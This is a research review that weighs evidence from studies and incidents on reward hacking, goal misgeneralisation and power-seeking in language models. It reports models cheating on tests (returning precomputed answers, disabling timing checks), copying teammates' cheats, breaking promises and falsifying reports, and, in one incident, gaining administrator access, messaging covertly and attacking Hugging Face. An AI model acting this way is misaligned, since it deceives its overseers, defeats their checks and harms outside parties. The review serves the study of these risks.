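In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports many examples of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. One task required o3 to write a fast program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing check. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring function, and it cheated in every run of one of those tasks.

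The model often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether a plan to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking it not to cheat made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks also earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. Predicting reward hacking therefore requires some knowledge of the agent, in addition to knowing that the measure is flawed and that the agent has an incentive to score well.

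These results are relevant to the condition that a system must optimise hard enough to find loopholes. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that a system will find any, but o3 found several. The results don't show whether true value declines as training continues. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless because it was easy to notice.

o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR infers that it learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. The tests are thus indirect evidence about the reward in training, and direct evidence only of how a learned habit generalises.

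METR (2026) also shows how badly a score can misrepresent what it is meant to measure. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusts neither figure, but it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

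Little of this counts as a successful prediction by the formal models, whose general idea came from cases that people already knew about. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated boat that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race. DeepMind researchers included the boat in a list of such cases in 2020. Skalse and colleagues' theorem came two years later, and it implies only that some reversal exists, so it is consistent with a cheating rate of either 0.7 per cent or 100 per cent.

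A more demanding prediction is that cheating gets worse as systems optimise harder. Rogero works for MIRI, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, but his survey reports mixed results on the related question of whether more capable AI systems cheat more. Two comparisons found that they generally do, each with an exception for one family of systems, and a third found that they cheat less. A system's capability isn't the same as how hard it optimises a proxy, so these results neither refute nor clearly support the models of decline.

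### What happens when agents see one another's work?

Most of the simplified models contain a single agent, but Vaid (2026) tested multiple agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 language model agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

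When agents of the main model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When one extra sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive the sentence. Agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat used the same approach 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for agents who saw only honest work.

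Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The agents' training and the faulty test stayed the same, so neither can explain why the cheating rate rose from 4 to 94 per cent. The cause was what agents saw other agents do, which the models of reward hacking have no way to represent. Vaid based his predictions on research into how people follow social norms, and he recorded them before each experiment. Their success supports that research more than it supports any theorem about proxies. The social explanation is still incomplete, because many agents copied cheats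 that the record labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents who see a cheat also learn a method that works.

The experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The rates of cheating therefore don't show how often it starts or spreads in ordinary use.

### Does learning to cheat lead to wider harm?

The argument for catastrophe needs a link between exploiting a test and having harmful goals. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with an older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, by training it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat then behaved worse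 in unrelated situations, including one where a trading assistant could expand its own programme by framing a human colleague. Behaviour did not worsen in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

In another version, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the tests of wider behaviour as models that had never cheated. Both versions used the same faulty tests and the same reward for passing them. If optimising a bad proxy were enough to cause the wider harm, changing the description shouldn't have prevented it.

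Jose and Stastny suggest that the models had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. They tried to break this association by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents.

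These results bear on whether one step in the argument makes the next more likely. None of the simplified models of reward hacking predicted such a link. In those models, a system that exploits a proxy pursues only that proxy. The experiment used one AI model and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show how common the link is. An earlier replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from describing cheating as acceptable.

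### Which goal does training produce?

A system that does what its developers want and a system that does whatever earns a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took copies of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained each further on invented documents. In the documents given to some copies, the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's answers) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the documents given to the others, the two preferences were reversed.

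The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the copies had a chance to falsify a report.

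They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late copies followed the grader more than the early ones did when its preference conflicted with someone else's. Training had much less effect on which side the copies took when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, so it had increased the grader's influence in particular.

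This is the best evidence so far that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a large commercial training run. It also bears on the reward hacking models' condition that the system pursues the measure itself. Turner had warned that rewards don't specify a system's goal. These results are compatible with his warning, but they suggest that o3 moved closer to pursuing the measure as training went on. Højmark and colleagues emphasise that the tendency depends on the setting, so it may not be a stable objective. They also can't tell whether a copy values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which matters for predicting what it would do with no grader present.

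The claim that training can produce an unintended goal doesn't by itself imply that the goal will be pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues did expect this, because pleasing the grader earns high scores in almost any task. Their prediction was only partly tested on new data, though, since earlier work had already found that o3 reasoned more about graders as the same training run continued.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model to fail in a chosen way. It could respond as "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or as "Bob", who did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40 per cent to zero. The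 model kept its ability to answer the B questions, but training had taught it always to respond as Alice, who refused them.

The experimenters put Alice and Bob there, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. The accompanying mathematics is more general. It treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and assumes that training changes only their probabilities. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other. So training may magnify a small initial bias toward an intended or an unintended goal, even though correct rewards can't distinguish between them.

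### Have AI systems sought power?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable models at the time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings on motives, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish, them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

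The companies could have withdrawn from the assessment without explanation. They could also remove confidential details, although METR reports that it knows of no other removals that mattered to its conclusions. Much more capable models have appeared since the assessment.

Even taken at face value, the finding is weak evidence against the theorems. METR judged that agents might have been able to start running without permission but couldn't have survived a determined effort to shut them down. An agent that wanted power would probably have done better to wait, and an agent with no interest in power would also have done nothing, so we can't tell from this observation which kind these agents were. Tarsney's strongest argument concerns an agent with a good chance of almost complete control, which these agents didn't have.

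A later incident is closer to what some of the risk models describe. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access and fixed the flaws, but within days the models found another way to communicate. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

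The AI models took access they didn't already have because it helped with a task. Levinstein and Rushing thought capable systems would predictably seek this kind of power, the ability to achieve a particular goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also fits, since its agent takes resources whenever doing so gains more than it uses up. The model was published in 2015, so it predicted the general direction of the behaviour in advance, but not when it would occur or how far it would go. The incident doesn't support the argument from counting possible goals, because the AI models were pursuing an assigned task. It also doesn't show whether they would have kept the access after the test, as an agent with lasting goals would.

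### Objections to the tests

METR gave little weight to tests that place a model in an invented scenario and record whether it misbehaves. Models may recognise that the scenario is invented, which is one reason for caution. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the instructions.

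Jose and Stastny's results raise a doubt about that method. Their model appeared to accept the claims in the invented documents, but the documents didn't have the expected effect on what it learned later. Højmark and colleagues partly address this doubt, because they first tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still sided with the grader slightly more often on three of four tests. They also measured behaviour straight after the documents, whereas Jose and Stastny looked at the effect of further training.

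Small changes in wording can matter a great deal, as Vaid's extra sentence did. METR warns that its cheating rates depend partly on the instructions. A single rate is therefore weak evidence about a model's general character. Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative, because the artificial parts of the scenario stay the same.

Striking transcripts are weaker evidence than such comparisons. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they picked theirs selectively. Vaid notes that agents often cited a teammate's accepted cheat as their reason for copying it. But he trusts the experiments that changed only the label more, because a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its behavior.

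Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they have no comparison group. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face attack with a different goal or a different kind of training. Researchers need evidence from both real incidents and controlled experiments, and they have much less controlled evidence for power-seeking than for reward hacking.

### Why different systems may share an error

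A result that appears in several AI systems is stronger evidence if the systems differ enough. Vaid's main effect appeared in seven of the eight models he tested, but five of those seven came from OpenAI. If we count developers instead of models, much as Kuma and colleagues counted families of climate models, the effect appeared in three out of four. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This behavior may reflect its training, although Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

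Even AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. If Jose and Stastny are right that models learn from human writing to connect cheating with bad character, many models will make the same connection. Their agreement would then be evidence about what people write, and a system trained on different text might behave differently. Researchers would be wrong to count the result as support for a simplified model that ignores the text.

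The studies overlap too. Vaid took his problems from ImpossibleBench, as did Jose and Stastny, and both METR and Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3. Language models also did much of the judging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 created many of Jose and Stastny's test conversations and scored them, and Vaid used language models to confirm which agents had cheated. Relying on these judges is a small risk in Vaid's case, because a program can check whether code passes a faulty test. The risk is larger when the judge must decide whether a conversation was deceptive, since judges trained on similar text may misjudge the same conversations.

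### Predictions that could fail

The most useful new evidence would come from testing predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, for example, gives a lower limit on the share of agents that avoid shutdown, and this limit rises with the number of suitable alternatives. Researchers could train many agents on the same task, vary the number of alternatives, and see whether the share stays above the limit. If the share instead stays low however many alternatives there are, training is shaping the agents' goals in a way that the symmetry assumption leaves out.

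For reward hacking, a team could measure the errors of several proxies, use Kwa and colleagues' analysis to forecast whether true value will decline under each, and publish the forecasts before training any models on the proxies. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast for best-of-n sampling came close to this, but they fitted the shape of their curve to the data instead of deriving it from the proxy's errors.

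A similar test for goal misgeneralisation would estimate a learner's bias in one set of tasks and use it to predict which goal the learner will follow in another. Brown and Young did something like this in mazes. Testing a large language model this way would require a list of the goals its training could have produced. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of graders, users and developers is a start on such a list, but a very short one.
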